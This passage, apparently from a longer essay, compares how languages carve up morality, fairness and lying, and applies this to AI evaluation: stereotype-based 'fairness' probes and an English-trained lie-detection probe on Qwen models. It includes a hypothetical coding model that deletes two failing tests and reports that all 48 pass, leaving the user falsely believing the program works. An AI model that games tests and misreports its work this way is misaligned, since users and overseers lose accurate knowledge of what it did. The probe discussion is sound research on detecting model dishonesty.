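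The researchers then tried two other Chinese words on new groups. "Bu lunli", roughly "unethical", comes from a term for human relationships, and the 52 participants given this word often mentioned insults, fighting, unfilial conduct and adultery. Of the ten acts they mentioned most, only stealing and adultery were also on the American list of immoral acts. "Bu hefa", or "illegal", came closer to the American results. The 58 participants given this word often mentioned stealing, rape, killing and cheating, all among the top five American examples. But "illegal" does not mean the same as "immoral", because people can consistently call a law immoral or a legal act wrong. Dranseika and colleagues conclude that neither word solves the problem. They suggest that Chinese has separate words for offences against public propriety, personal relationships and the law, while English "immoral" can cover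 all three.

### A Mongolian word for morality

Mongolian acquired a word for "morality" only at the start of the Soviet era, to translate the European notion, which arrived through Russian. "Yos surtakhuun" combined an old word for custom, rule and the proper way of doing things with one for what people have been taught. In *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, Berniūnas (2019) asked 95 people, mostly students at the National University of Mongolia, to list examples. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Of these, 46 listed behaviour that was "yos surtakhuun" and 49 listed the opposite.

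Respect was the most common answer in the first group (41%) and disrespect in the second (33%). The second group's next most common answers were lying and being a burden on others, at 16% each. Stealing came up in 12% of the lists and violence in 8%, but only two people mentioned killing. Spitting and littering also appeared, but much less often than in China, where hardly anyone mentioned respect. A single "Asian" alternative to the Western concept would therefore fit these data badly. *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* also describes both similarities and differences in moral views among China, Japan and South Korea.

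The Mongolian evidence is thinner than the Chinese evidence. Participants listed only about three items each, at the end of a longer questionnaire, and Berniūnas worked alone when merging synonyms. He interprets several other answers as forms of respect, partly because a Mongolian acquaintance explained that lying to people is disrespectful. That may be true, but by that reasoning almost any offence against a person could count as disrespect.

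### The case for harm

Defenders of the harm theory can accept that different cultures condemn different acts. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) define harm as perceived rather than objective. On their account, people perceive harm when an intentional agent seems to damage a vulnerable victim. Their example is a man who intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried. "Gish" is a made-up word, but readers still judge that he did something immoral. The agent could also be a company or a god, the victim could be an animal or the environment, and the damage could be spiritual.

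According to Schein and Gray, people condemn an act when it breaks a norm, provokes negative feelings and seems harmful. The more harmful it seems, the more immoral they judge it. In their view, cultures have different values because they perceive harm in different places. Gray and Pratt (2025) restate this view in *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, and *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* supports it with twelve studies in which political opponents disagreed about who is vulnerable. However, those studies concern political differences, not differences between languages.

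If Chinese participants saw spitting as very harmful, this theory could explain why they called it immoral. But Buchtel and colleagues asked participants about the harm they themselves perceived, and among the Chinese, perceived harm was only weakly related to immorality. Schein and Gray object to questionnaires that give people ample time to answer, because they think people perceive harm intuitively. Slow answers might hide some of the harm participants saw in spitting, but they wouldn't explain why many Chinese participants rated killing as extremely harmful yet declined to call it immoral.

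A better defence is that the theory is about condemnation, whatever word people use for it. *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an essay on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, claims that people everywhere quickly judge obvious harms such as murder to be immoral. The Beijing results contradict this claim if judging something immoral means calling it "bu daode", but not if it means condemning it, because everyone in that group at least called killing wrong.

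### Judgements without the word "moral"

Researchers can test this defence by describing acts without using the disputed word. Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) did this with 566 participants, mostly students, at a university in Shenyang, in northeastern China. Each participant read three short scenarios and said whether the act was wrong. They then said whether it would still be wrong if their society and people they respected thought otherwise, and if it happened in a country where everyone accepted it. The researchers counted three yes answers as a strong conviction.

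By this measure, 95% of the Chinese participants strongly condemned teasing a disabled person, and 91% strongly condemned deliberately running over a squirrel. They clearly cared about harm, even though other Chinese participants seldom mention harmful acts as examples of "bu daode". 87% also strongly condemned spitting at a bus stop, and 67% condemned cursing in a restaurant full of children. *Moralization East and West* compares Chinese, American and Lithuanian participants by the same criteria. The Chinese participants moralized the standard categories, which include harm and fairness, slightly more than the other two groups, and only they strongly moralized uncultured behaviour.

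The Shenyang participants also rated six possible reasons for condemning each act. Across all the scenarios, the rating for "uncultured" was the best predictor of a strong conviction, and harm came second. The Chinese word evidently covers cruelty as well as bad manners, since teasing the disabled person scored about 6.5 on a seven-point scale for being uncultured and 6.0 for causing suffering. The ranking therefore doesn't show that participants cared more about manners than about suffering.

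Mongolian students also condemned harm when the question didn't use the word "immoral". Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016), in *Are there different moral domains?*, put similar questions to 266 students in Ulan Bator. Of the 43 who read about a man punching a stranger for fun, 41 called it wrong, and 34 of those said it would be wrong whatever a trusted authority or people in another country thought.

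Some students took the same view of acts in which they saw no harm. Eighteen thought eating noodles with one's hands would be wrong everywhere, and 13 of the 17 who answered the follow-up questions said it neither hurt anyone nor was unfair. Eight of the 17 who firmly condemned using a picture of the Dalai Lama for target practice said the same of that act. Across all the scenarios, perceived unfairness predicted firm condemnation and perceived harm did not, but the researchers treat this as inconclusive because the two perceptions overlapped so much.

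These cases count against the claim that perceived harm underlies all moral judgement. Schein and Gray could reply that their theory also includes spiritual damage, while the students were asked only about physical and psychological hurt. Spiritual damage might cover the case of the Dalai Lama's picture, but it is harder to apply to the noodles. Including more kinds of damage also leaves fewer cases that could count against the theory.

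The weaker claim that people widely condemn obvious harm has much better support. People in all these studies condemned it, which fits other evidence of shared moral rules. Even if the full theory is true, it is of limited help to a developer, because communities that agree that harm makes acts immoral may still disagree about who can be a victim and what counts as damage.

### Different examples or different concepts

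Another objection is that the studies reveal different typical examples, not different concepts. People asked to name a bird may think of a robin in one country and a parrot in another, but people in both countries know that an ostrich is a bird. This is a good objection to the free lists, but it is less persuasive against the sorting study, in which everyone saw the same acts and most of the Beijing students still didn't choose "immoral" for killing.

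However, the sorting study can't rule out that participants chose "immoral isn't the best word" because they found the word too weak. An English speaker might similarly say that "unkind" isn't the best word for a massacre, although a massacre is certainly unkind. If "bu daode" works like this, the word does apply to killing, and the students were only avoiding an understatement. A follow-up study could test this by asking participants whether someone who says that killing is not "bu daode" has made a mistake.

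Understatement can't fully explain how people use "bu daode". If it were simply a milder word than "immoral", people should apply it to minor wrongs in general, but only 33% of the Beijing students applied it to being inconsiderate of others' feelings, and 15% to breaking the law.

Dranseika and colleagues give several reasons to think the difference goes beyond words. Anthropologists and psychologists have long used free lists to study how people represent categories, and in the scenario studies, which avoid the word, Chinese participants also moralized uncultured acts. They also cite the philosopher Edouard Machery's argument that if the moral domain were a fundamental part of human thought, every language would have a word for it. Machery's argument is weak, because people can make a distinction without having a word for it.

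Their best argument is that a concept depends partly on its contrasts with others. If "immoral" contrasts with "ill-mannered" and "bu daode" doesn't, the two may be different concepts. But English and Chinese speakers could also share a concept of serious wrongdoing and have different conceptions of what belongs under it. To tell which is true, researchers would have to find out which reasons and corrections each group accepts from the other, and none of these studies did that.

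The samples also limit the conclusions. Most participants were young, urban and at university, and Dranseika and colleagues compared Chinese students and university staff with American online workers, whose median age was about eight years higher. Students may also remember what they learned at school, where official Chinese policy links moral education with "civilized behavior". But in the third study by Buchtel and colleagues, the online Chinese adults were 30 on average and differed significantly from the Beijing students on only two of the 26 acts, so student samples alone probably don't explain the result in China. They might explain it in Mongolia, and Berniūnas notes that older people and herders there may emphasize other things.

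## Whether fairness is an English concept

"Immoral" has a standard translation in Chinese, though the two words apply to different acts. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues in *English* (2006) that "fair" has no exact equivalent in any other language and that fairness is a modern invention of English speakers. If she is right, a developer who tests a model for fairness holds it to an English standard, whichever languages the test covers. She has good evidence that many languages divide these meanings among their words differently from English, but much weaker evidence that people without the word lack the concept.

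### Wierzbicka's analysis of "fair"

Definitions of "fair" often rely on words such as "just" and "equitable", which are equally hard to translate. Wierzbicka instead paraphrases "fair" in a small vocabulary that she thinks every language has, including "people", "do", "want", "know", "good", "bad" and "because". The method excludes artificial symbols and labels, according to its website, NSM Approach, so speakers of any language can in principle judge whether a paraphrase fits.

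Her paraphrase of "that's not fair" runs to about a dozen lines. In condensed form, it contains three thoughts:

1. This person did something bad, and others who hear of it will agree, because they think alike about such things.
2. People who want to do things with others know that they may do some things but not others, because the others would suffer for it.
3. This person did something of the forbidden kind, so other people can say "you can't do things like this".

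"That's fair" has the same background but denies that the person did anything forbidden.

The paraphrase doesn't mention equal amounts. An only child can call a father strict but fair, even though he has no other children to treat equally. To be fair, a father who forbids television before homework has to allow it once the homework is done. A price can be unfair where buyers and sellers accept common standards, but Wierzbicka thinks it would be ridiculous to complain of an unfair price in a market where vendors quote each customer a different price. Many English speakers now think of equality first when they define fairness, but she regards equality as a prominent example of fairness, not its meaning. On that view, equal shares would be one conception of fairness among several.

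Wierzbicka argues that a king can be "just" but not "fair", and a teacher can be "fair" but not "just". A teacher does things with the students under rules that bind them all, whereas a king stands above his subjects. Her paraphrase of "just" therefore starts with a place where some people are above others and can bring them good or harm by what they say. In this paraphrase, just rulers want wrongdoers to suffer and their victims to receive something good. She also says that rules are fair or unfair while laws are just or unjust. But English speakers also complain of unfair laws, so the boundary is less sharp than she suggests.

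Other languages don't separate "fair" from "just" where English does. In Polish, Wierzbicka's native language, the nearest word to "just" also applies to teachers and parents. When the psychologist Jean Piaget asked French-speaking children for examples of what was not "juste", they mentioned lying, stealing and breaking things as well as cheating at games and cutting unequal pieces of cake. His English translator usually wrote "fair", so readers could think Piaget had studied a narrower concept than he had.

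### Wilson's argument against the economists

The economist Bart Wilson used this analysis to criticise research on the ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and otherwise neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. But Henrich (2000) reports that proposers in industrial societies offer 40% to 50% on average, and that responders often refuse offers below 20%. Many economists conclude that people care about fairness.

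An influential model, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, treats fairness as a dislike of unequal outcomes:

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here U is a player's satisfaction, x is the player's own money and y is the other player's. The number α measures how much the player minds having less than the other, and β how much the player minds having more. If the proposer offers $2 out of $10, the responder's satisfaction is 2 − 6α from accepting and 0 from refusing, so a responder whose α is above one third will refuse.

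Wilson disagrees with this account of fairness. In a January 2009 article for *The Atlantic*, which ALTA's *Does Fairness Translate?* quotes at length, he traced the word to games. In baseball, a ball that lands outside the lines is foul, not unfair. Wilson (2012), in *Contra Private Fairness*, concludes that the rules of fair behaviour lie in people's connections to their culture, not in a private formula like the one above. Smith and Wilson (2014), in *Fair and Impartial Spectators in Experimental Economic Behavior*, find a similar idea in Adam Smith, whose impartial spectator judges, like a referee, whether someone has followed the rules that apply.

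These views make different predictions when the circumstances change but the sums of money don't. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) mentions experiments in which proposers who had won their role in a trivia contest offered less, and responders accepted lower offers. Lecture slides from Columbia University (2017) describe two other experiments, by Nelson and by Sutter, in which responders' decisions depended on what else the proposer could have offered. The formula contains only x and y, so it can't explain either result without additional terms. These results support Wilson's claim that fairness depends on context, but they don't imply that "fair" is untranslatable.

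### A missing word and a missing concept

James Surowiecki replied to Wilson in *The New Yorker* the next day. He pointed out that English has no single word for the German "Schadenfreude", but nobody concludes that Americans take no pleasure in other people's failures. He added that people in almost every country refuse unfair offers in the ultimatum game, although they disagree about which offers are unfair. Wilson answered that average offers range from 26% to 48% across cultures, and from 28% to 44% within the United States when experimenters change the set-up. The American figures weaken any argument from language, because offers vary nearly as much among people who share the word "fair" as they do across cultures.

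In Language Log's *No word for fair?* (2009), the linguist Mark Liberman took Wierzbicka's scholarship seriously but found no convincing evidence that language affects how people play. One reader explained that a Swedish child shouting "that's not fair" uses a word that also means "just". Rawls's "justice as fairness" would therefore become "justice as justice", so his Swedish translator chose a word closer to "reasonableness". A Slovenian reader, however, offered separate words, "pošten" for "fair" and "pravičen" for "just". If "pošten" also fits Wierzbicka's examples of fathers, prices and comments, Slovenian is a counterexample to her claim.

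The same reader recalled that Slovenian children nevertheless shout "To ni fer!", using the English word. Wierzbicka's daughters, who grew up in Australia, also used the English word when speaking Polish, and she takes this as a sign that Polish has no equivalent. The Slovenian case shows that children may borrow a word even when their language has its own.

Wierzbicka goes further and says that fairness can hardly guide speakers of most or all other languages, because they have no such concept. Her own method counts against this. If she can paraphrase "fair" in words that every language has, then a Polish speaker can express the same thought in a few sentences, and may already have had it.

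To show that people lack the concept, researchers would have to show that those people don't make the distinction even when they don't have to express it in a single word. Researchers could describe someone cheating at cards, someone jumping a queue and someone breaking a vase, and ask which two acts are most alike and why. A French child may call all three "pas juste" and still see that the cheat and the queue-jumper took advantage of others who were following the rules. Researchers could also teach people a new word from a few examples and see whether they apply it to new cases as English speakers apply "fair".

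Wierzbicka repeats a story about Ann, an Aboriginal Australian with a sick daughter, who asks her friend Janet, the storekeeper's wife, to open the shop on a Saturday afternoon. Janet says no, because everyone has to buy food in the morning and others would want the same favour. Ann regards Janet as a sister and thinks Janet isn't behaving like a good one. Wierzbicka concludes that Ann's culture has no concept of fairness. But Ann may understand the rule and think that a sister's need matters more. We could test this by asking how Ann would react if Janet then opened the shop for another "sister" with a similar need. If Ann objected that Janet had applied the rule to only one of them, she would be using something very like the concept of fairness.

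### The ultimatum game in fifteen societies

Henrich and colleagues provide a better test than comparisons between students. Twelve field researchers ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Players were anonymous to one another, played once and divided at least a day's wages. The table gives results for seven of the groups.

| Group | Average offer | Offers refused | Offers of 20% or less refused |
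|---|---|---|---|
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |

Refusing low offers is not a human universal. The Tsimane and the Quichua accepted them, as did the Machiguenga, whom Surowiecki treated as an exception. Offers of 30% of the money or less made up 47% of offers to the Tsimane and 57% of offers to the Quichua, and nobody refused one.

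Differences in vocabulary don't explain the results well either. Earlier studies found that students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo played much alike, despite their different languages. The Hadza share a language, but those in the largest camp offered 40% on average and those in the smaller camps 27%. Two features of economic life explain the results better, together accounting for 47% of the variation in average offers: how much a group's livelihood depends on cooperation beyond the family, and how far the group is integrated into markets. These comparisons can't rule out an effect of language, since the groups differ in many other ways. A more direct test would be to ask bilingual people to play in one of their languages, chosen at random.

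Someone who refuses an offer gives up money, so they must care about something besides their own payment in the game, but the refusal doesn't show what. The Hadza often try to avoid sharing meat and share it because they fear gossip and ostracism, so a Hadza responder may be punishing a stingy proposer. The Au and Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below half. Henrich and colleagues suggest that this reflects local gift-giving, in which accepting a large gift creates a debt and makes the receiver subordinate.

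A dislike of inequality can't explain those refusals. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, accepting $6 out of $10 gives the responder 6 − 2β. β is less than 1 in their model, so the result is always above 4 and the responder should accept. In *Homo Æqualis*, Barr, Wallace and colleagues (2009) found that differences in inequality aversion alone could explain much, but not all, of the behaviour in three bargaining games across fifteen societies.

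Accepting a low offer is equally poor evidence that someone lacks the concept. A Tsimane responder may think an offer is unfair and still prefer the money to nothing. A Language Log reader also observed that an offer of one dollar breaks none of the game's rules. People who call it unfair must therefore have in mind either an unwritten rule about sharing or a kind of fairness that isn't about rules.

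Players' own explanations can help identify the rule. The Orma, herders in Kenya, also played a game in which each person could contribute to a common fund. They named it after the harambee, a local collection for projects such as schools and roads. Wealthier Orma contributed more, as they are expected to in a real harambee, but wealth made no difference to their offers in the ultimatum game. This suggests that the Orma were following a rule for a familiar situation rather than acting on a general taste for equality, which fits Wilson's account.

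### What a "fairness direction" represents

Researchers who name a direction in a model's activations face the same problem as economists who name a refusal. Xu and colleagues took their examples of fairness from StereoSet, a set of English sentences that contrasts statements repeating a stereotype about a group with statements that go against it. Avoiding stereotypes is one part of treating people fairly, but it has little to do with how to divide money.

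Suppose Ruth and Tomas earn $120 for painting a house. Ruth works eight hours and Tomas four. They agreed beforehand that whoever found the customer would get $100 and the other $20. Tomas found the customer. Three texts describe the same job in neutral language but report different divisions of the money. The table shows how four standards would classify the texts.

| Ruth / Tomas | Equal shares | Proportional to hours | Agreed rule | No stereotypes |
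|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 / $60 | fair | unfair | unfair | fair |
| $80 / $40 | unfair | fair | unfair | fair |
| $20 / $100 | unfair | unfair | fair | fair |

The last standard accepts all three divisions because none of the texts generalises about a group. If each text added that women are slow painters, this standard would reject all three, but the results under the other standards would not change. The agreed rule is closest to Wierzbicka's analysis, although an English speaker could also ask whether the agreement itself was fair.

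A developer could easily miss these differences. If Ruth and Tomas had worked the same hours and agreed to share equally, each division would get the same label under all of the first three standards. A probe trained only on such cases might track any of the three. To separate the standards, the developer needs examples in which the hours, the shares and the agreement vary independently.

The StereoSet sentences are still about stereotypes when translated into other languages. The researchers labelled these examples "fairness", but a direction found from them should be called a stereotype direction unless tests on other kinds of case support a broader name. If the direction gave the $80 / $40 text the highest fairness score, and still scored payment by hours highest when the researchers changed the people, the work and the agreement, they would have some reason to say it also tracks proportionality.

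## Lying and honesty across languages

A check for lying has to separate lies from mistakes, jokes and misleading truths, and people draw these lines in somewhat different places. This makes honesty a harder test case than it looks. It looks easier than fairness because people who would divide $120 differently can still agree, in any language, that Paris is the capital of France.

Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer (2022), in *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, give the example of Kevin, who finds an empty cigarette packet in the trash and confronts his wife Sally, who smokes in secret. The packet is Sally's, but she answers, truthfully, that Evelyn was there yesterday and is a smoker. Her answer is a misleading implication, because it leads Kevin to a false conclusion through true statements. If she had told him that the packet was Evelyn's, she would have lied. If she had told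 him this because she mistakenly believed it, most English speakers would consider it a false statement but not a lie. Dishonesty is a wider notion that covers the lie, the misleading answer and perhaps also hiding the packet and saying nothing.

### The standard definition

Erut (2021), in *Lying*, an anthropology dissertation, sets out the classic philosophical definition as four conditions:

1. The speaker states something to a listener.
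2. The speaker believes that it is false.
3. It is in fact false.
4. The speaker states it in order to deceive the listener.

The first condition separates lying from other deception. A man who packs a suitcase to make his partner think he is leaving deceives her, but he hasn't stated anything. The second separates lies from mistakes. Many philosophers drop the third, and Weissman and Terkourafi (2018), in *Are false implicatures lies?*, mention it only as an addition in some versions. Without it, someone who tries to lie and accidentally tells the truth has still lied.

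The fourth condition keeps actors and people telling jokes from counting as liars, but it may exclude too much. In the film *Spartacus*, a Roman general asks which of his prisoners is Spartacus, and one slave after another claims to be. They seem to be lying, though they can't expect the general to believe them all. Fallis therefore proposed a different definition in *Lying as a violation of Grice's first maxim of quality*. On this definition, you lie if you say what you believe to be false when you believe that a conversational norm against doing so is in effect. It still excludes actors, who aren't under that norm on stage.

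Communities may differ over when the norm is in effect. *The case* (Senft, 2008) describes a variety of speech among the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea called "biga sopa", which covers joking, lying and indirect speech. It is their default way of talking, and speakers don't vouch for what they say in it. An outsider who labelled every knowing falsehood in a Trobriand conversation as a lie would probably count far too many lies.

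### Lying as a prototype

In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay suggested that "lie" has no strict definition. They thought people compare each case with a prototype, or clearest example, in which a statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. They expected people to call a case a lie more readily the more of these elements it had. Coleman and Kay wrote eight stories, one for each combination of the three elements, and asked Americans to rate each from 1 (surely not a lie) to 7 (surely a lie). The table shows five of the stories, with the names Erut later used.

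| Story | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moe ate the cake and blames the dog | yes | yes | yes |
| Sam tells his hostess that her dismal party was terrific | yes | yes | no |
| Katerina says she is sick to avoid a test, and turns out to have a fever | no | yes | yes |
| Johana, asked if she has seen her ex-boyfriend, says only that he has been ill, though they had a date last night | no | no | yes |
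| A nurse confuses two patients' charts and gives the wrong answer | yes | no | no |

The Americans gave most weight to belief, then to the intention to deceive, and least to actual falsity. Other researchers translated the stories, and *Lying Without Saying Something False?* (Reins, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) summarises the results. Saudi participants ranked these in the same order as the Americans. Participants in Ecuador and Spain also put belief first, but they put falsity ahead of intention. Participants in Indonesia and Japan put falsity first. A dissertation by Adha also found that Indonesian and Chinese respondents put falsity first and disregarded belief, while Hungarians and Russians put belief first.

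Erut and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, with 1,307 people in ten countries and eleven languages, including Arabic, isiZulu, Mandarin and Ukrainian. Participants read all eight stories and said how far they agreed that each speaker had lied. In the combined results, intention had the largest effect (1.73 on the scale of the statistical model), followed by falsity (1.44) and belief (1.16). The three elements affected judgements in every sample except the speakers of Shipibo, a Peruvian language, for whom an interviewer translated the stories on the spot. The three effects differed clearly in size in Morocco and Ukraine but were similar in China, South Korea, Peru and the United States.

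These results don't fit the earlier rankings. Japan was the only country where belief counted for more than falsity, the reverse of the earlier Japanese result, and Chinese participants didn't disregard belief. Erut points out that the earlier studies ranked the stories by their average scores without checking whether the differences could be due to chance. All these studies also use only one story for each combination. Sam's compliment, for instance, is the only knowing falsehood that isn't meant to deceive, so people's views on flattering a boss's wife affect the estimates. A claim that one nation's concept of lying is "about" falsity and another's is "about" belief therefore needs better evidence than these rankings.

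The wording of the question also matters. When Erut asked whether the speaker had "told a lie", falsity had a slightly larger effect than intention, perhaps because a person can pass on someone else's lie without lying. Japanese and Korean have no simple way to distinguish telling a lie from lying, so the versions in those languages used "transmitted a lie". When Erut asked whether the speaker had done something bad, intention mattered most and belief had almost no effect.

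### Honest mistakes and failed predictions

The largest reported differences between languages concern whether people can be lying when they believe what they say. The anthropologist Eve Danziger lived among the Mopan Maya of southern Belize, whose word "tus" is the usual translation of "lying". One evening a neighbour, distraught over a friend's death, vowed to catch the early bus to the funeral. She didn't appear the next morning, and Danziger's hostess said the neighbour had lied.

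The hostess may have thought the neighbour never meant to go, so Danziger designed a test. *Danziger on Grice* (Speranza, 2011) quotes it at length. A man who wants to get drunk tells his wife he is going to see his younger brother. She believes him and repeats this to her mother. On the way he happens to meet his brother, so what he said comes true. After each episode, Danziger asked 15 Mopan and 13 American listeners whether the speaker had lied. All the Americans said the wife hadn't. According to Danziger, the Mopan count a false statement as "tus" whether or not the speaker knows it is false, and don't count a true one even if the speaker thinks it is false.

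Danziger reports that "tus" always carries some disapproval, which counts against translating it as just "falsehood" instead of "lie". She also found that the Mopan judge wrongdoing in general by the damage done, and don't accept "I didn't mean to" as a defence even from a child. If so, Mopan and English speakers might share a concept of blameworthy falsehood but disagree about what makes a falsehood blameworthy. The samples are too small and too different to support a stronger conclusion. The Americans were college-educated and wrote down their answers in a group, while the Mopan, few of whom had gone beyond primary school, answered aloud one at a time.

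Erut, working with H. Clark Barrett and Kristopher Smith, found a narrower difference in Shuar and Achuar communities in the Ecuadorian Amazon. In one story, a doctor carefully examines a girl and tells her parents that she will die of cancer within six months, but she is still alive a year later. In another, Carl promises to attend a meeting but misses it because he can't cross a flooded river. Among the first 67 participants, the estimated probability of calling the doctor a liar was about 90%, compared with about 30% for Carl. The researchers gave versions of both stories to 1,950 people in thirteen other populations and found no such gap in any of them.

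The researchers then varied the stories. Participants' judgments depended on whether the speaker had made a prediction or a promise. The reliability of the medical test, the seriousness of the outcome, and whether the speaker was an expert or a member of the community made no clear difference. Even a man who said he was sure it would rain tomorrow counted as a liar when it stayed dry. In several stories, most participants said both that the speaker believed his statement and that he had lied. Erut suggests that these communities think some people can know the future, for example through visions, and that nobody should assert what they don't know. The researchers noticed the contrast between predictions and promises only after seeing some of the results, so this explanation needs a new test.

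The interviews were in Spanish, and the thirteen comparison groups included other Ecuadorians, so sharing the word "mentir" didn't lead people to apply it to the same statements. A developer could test a medical chatbot for lying in Spanish, satisfy most Spanish speakers, and still approve forecasts that people in a Shuar village would call lies.

### Misleading truths

Reins and colleagues studied Sally's kind of deception in Russia and Britain. In one story, Emma buys a house with inherited money and soon afterwards wins the lottery. When an acquaintance asks how she could afford the house, Emma wants to hide the inheritance. In one version, she says that she won the lottery and bought the house last year, which is true but suggests that the winnings paid for it. In another, she says nothing and shows a photograph of herself in front of the house with a giant lottery check. Participants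 rated how strongly they agreed that she had lied, from 1 to 7.

The researchers analysed answers from 136 people in Moscow, 97 Russians living in Western countries and 300 people in Britain. All three groups tended to call most types of indirect deception lying, even when the deceiver said nothing. They were less likely to call a remark a lie if it misled only because of its context, such as a general comment that lottery wins let people buy their dream houses. The Moscow group's ratings were somewhat lower than the British ones, but the difference was statistically clear only for wordless actions, where it was about a third of a standard deviation. The Moscow participants, mostly psychology students, also found the cases less misleading, so their lower ratings may reflect seeing less deception in the cases rather than having a different concept of lying.

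*Against PCI GCI uniformity* reports that German and Mandarin speakers both drew a sharper division between kinds of implication. They treated a false implication as a lie when it came from particular words, as when someone says that "some" children failed a test when in fact all of them did, but not when it depended on the context. Johana's answer about her ex-boyfriend is of the second kind. Its average ratings in the earlier studies ranged from 3.19 in Saudi Arabia to 4.84 in Ecuador, on either side of the midpoint of 4.

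English speakers also disagree about such cases, or at least their answers depend heavily on the materials. Weissman and Terkourafi found that people strongly rated only a couple of types of false implication as lies. Wiegmann and colleagues gave 400 participants fourteen cases, and the participants judged ten to be lies. A later experiment by Wiegmann (2023) with 222 English speakers helps explain the conflict. People were more likely to call an implication a lie when the story spelled out what the speaker implied and that the speaker meant to deceive. How the story is written may therefore matter more than whether the reader is British or Russian.

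Speakers of different languages widely agree on what a typical lie is. In all the samples Erut ranked, Moe's story about the dog was the clearest lie, and an honest, true answer about stolen French fries was the least like a lie. Judgements vary more when one element of a typical lie is missing, as in mistakes, failed predictions, polite compliments, accidental truths and misleading truths.

### A lie detector trained in English

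In *Rift* (June 2026), Petr Nyoma of Harmonic Labs trained a probe on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using true and false English answers about capital cities. The probe then separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.0.

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Three lies and three honest answers form nine pairs, and if the lie scores higher in eight of them, the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUC of 1.0 in one language means that every lie in that language scored higher than every honest answer. One threshold still may not work in all five languages, because the scores could all be higher in German than in Chinese.

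Nyoma counted a false answer as a lie if the model gave the correct answer when asked plainly. To produce lies, the study mainly used a roleplay prompt that told the model to stay in character in a story where a certain fact was different. Because such prompts are longer than plain questions, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler until the lengths matched, which didn't change the result.

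Padding removes the difference in length, but not the difference between playing a game and answering a question. Nyoma raises this concern about a related experiment, in which a probe trained on lies about geography also detected lies about science and history. All those lies came from one roleplay template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template. An instruction to play a game keeps its meaning when translated, so a probe might recognise it across languages too. In other tests, probes also transferred between the roleplay prompt and a bluffing game, though less well, with an average AUC of 0.87 within a single model family. That suggests they detected something beyond the template, but those tests didn't compare languages.

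Steering gives another reason for caution. When Nyoma added a deception direction to the same Qwen model's activations, the model produced dreamlike fiction, with "Snowfall" in place of Everest, rather than plausible lies. The direction may partly represent make-believe, which would explain this result. By the standard definition, an actor who says something false in character isn't lying, so some of the training examples may not have been lies in the ordinary English sense.

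Even if the probe does detect lying, its success in five languages tells us little about whose concept of lying it has learned, because the test used only outright falsehoods about questions the model could answer correctly. Britons, Russians, the Mopan and the Shuar would probably all call such a statement a lie if a person made it in earnest. A probe for either the Mopan or the American concept could therefore score 1.0 on this test. The result does suggest that the model represents something about these answers in a similar way in different languages.

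Researchers would have to test the probe on the disputed cases to find out which concept it fits. Nyoma compared lies with mistakes, but used a different measure, residual rank, which reflects how widely a model's activations spread across directions. On a larger Qwen model and on Phi-3, a model from another family, lies scored higher than honest errors. On the small Qwen model, errors also scored higher than correct answers, so the measure partly tracked uncertainty. None of these comparisons covered several languages, and the study didn't test misleading truths, polite untruths or omissions.

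### A technical definition of dishonesty

A developer could reply that a safety check needs only a technical concept of lying, not anyone's ordinary one. A model would count as dishonest when it asserts something that it represents as false. This definition classifies a polite compliment the same way in Seoul and in Quito, and it separates a model that hides what it has learned from one that is merely wrong. It may be all a developer needs for the cases in Nyoma's study.

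The technical definition of honesty works less well for answers that are true but misleading. Suppose a user asks a coding model to repair a program that fails two of its 50 tests, and the model deletes those two tests instead. When the user asks how the tests went, the model answers that all 48 tests in the file pass. The user, who has forgotten how many tests there were, now believes that the program works. The model is still honest by the technical definition, because it represents every part of its answer as true.

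If the developer extended the definition to cover what a model implies, somebody would have to decide what each answer implies. The studies of Sally, Emma and Johana show that people's verdicts on implied falsehoods change with the wording and the context, so the definition would again depend on the judgement of particular readers.

It would be better to call a model dishonest when it gives an answer that it expects to leave the listener with a false belief. This definition covers the deleted tests and the cigarette packet without relying on any community's word for lying, but it does depend on what particular listeners will infer. Sam's compliment misleads nobody where everyone praises the host's party, but where listeners expect guests to be frank, it misleads them. To check a model by this definition, researchers would need examples from the listeners it serves.

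Even then, they would have to decide which false beliefs matter. Wiegmann and colleagues discuss a dying woman who asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor knows that the son has died in an accident, but tells her only about seeing him yesterday, when he was fine. Under the definition by effect, this is dishonest. People would disagree about whether a model should answer as the doctor did.

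Applying the technical definition also requires a way to find out what a model represents as false. Asking the model directly works for questions about capital cities. But a model might answer a question correctly in English and wrongly in Chinese, so the same false statement could count as a lie in English and a mistake in Chinese.

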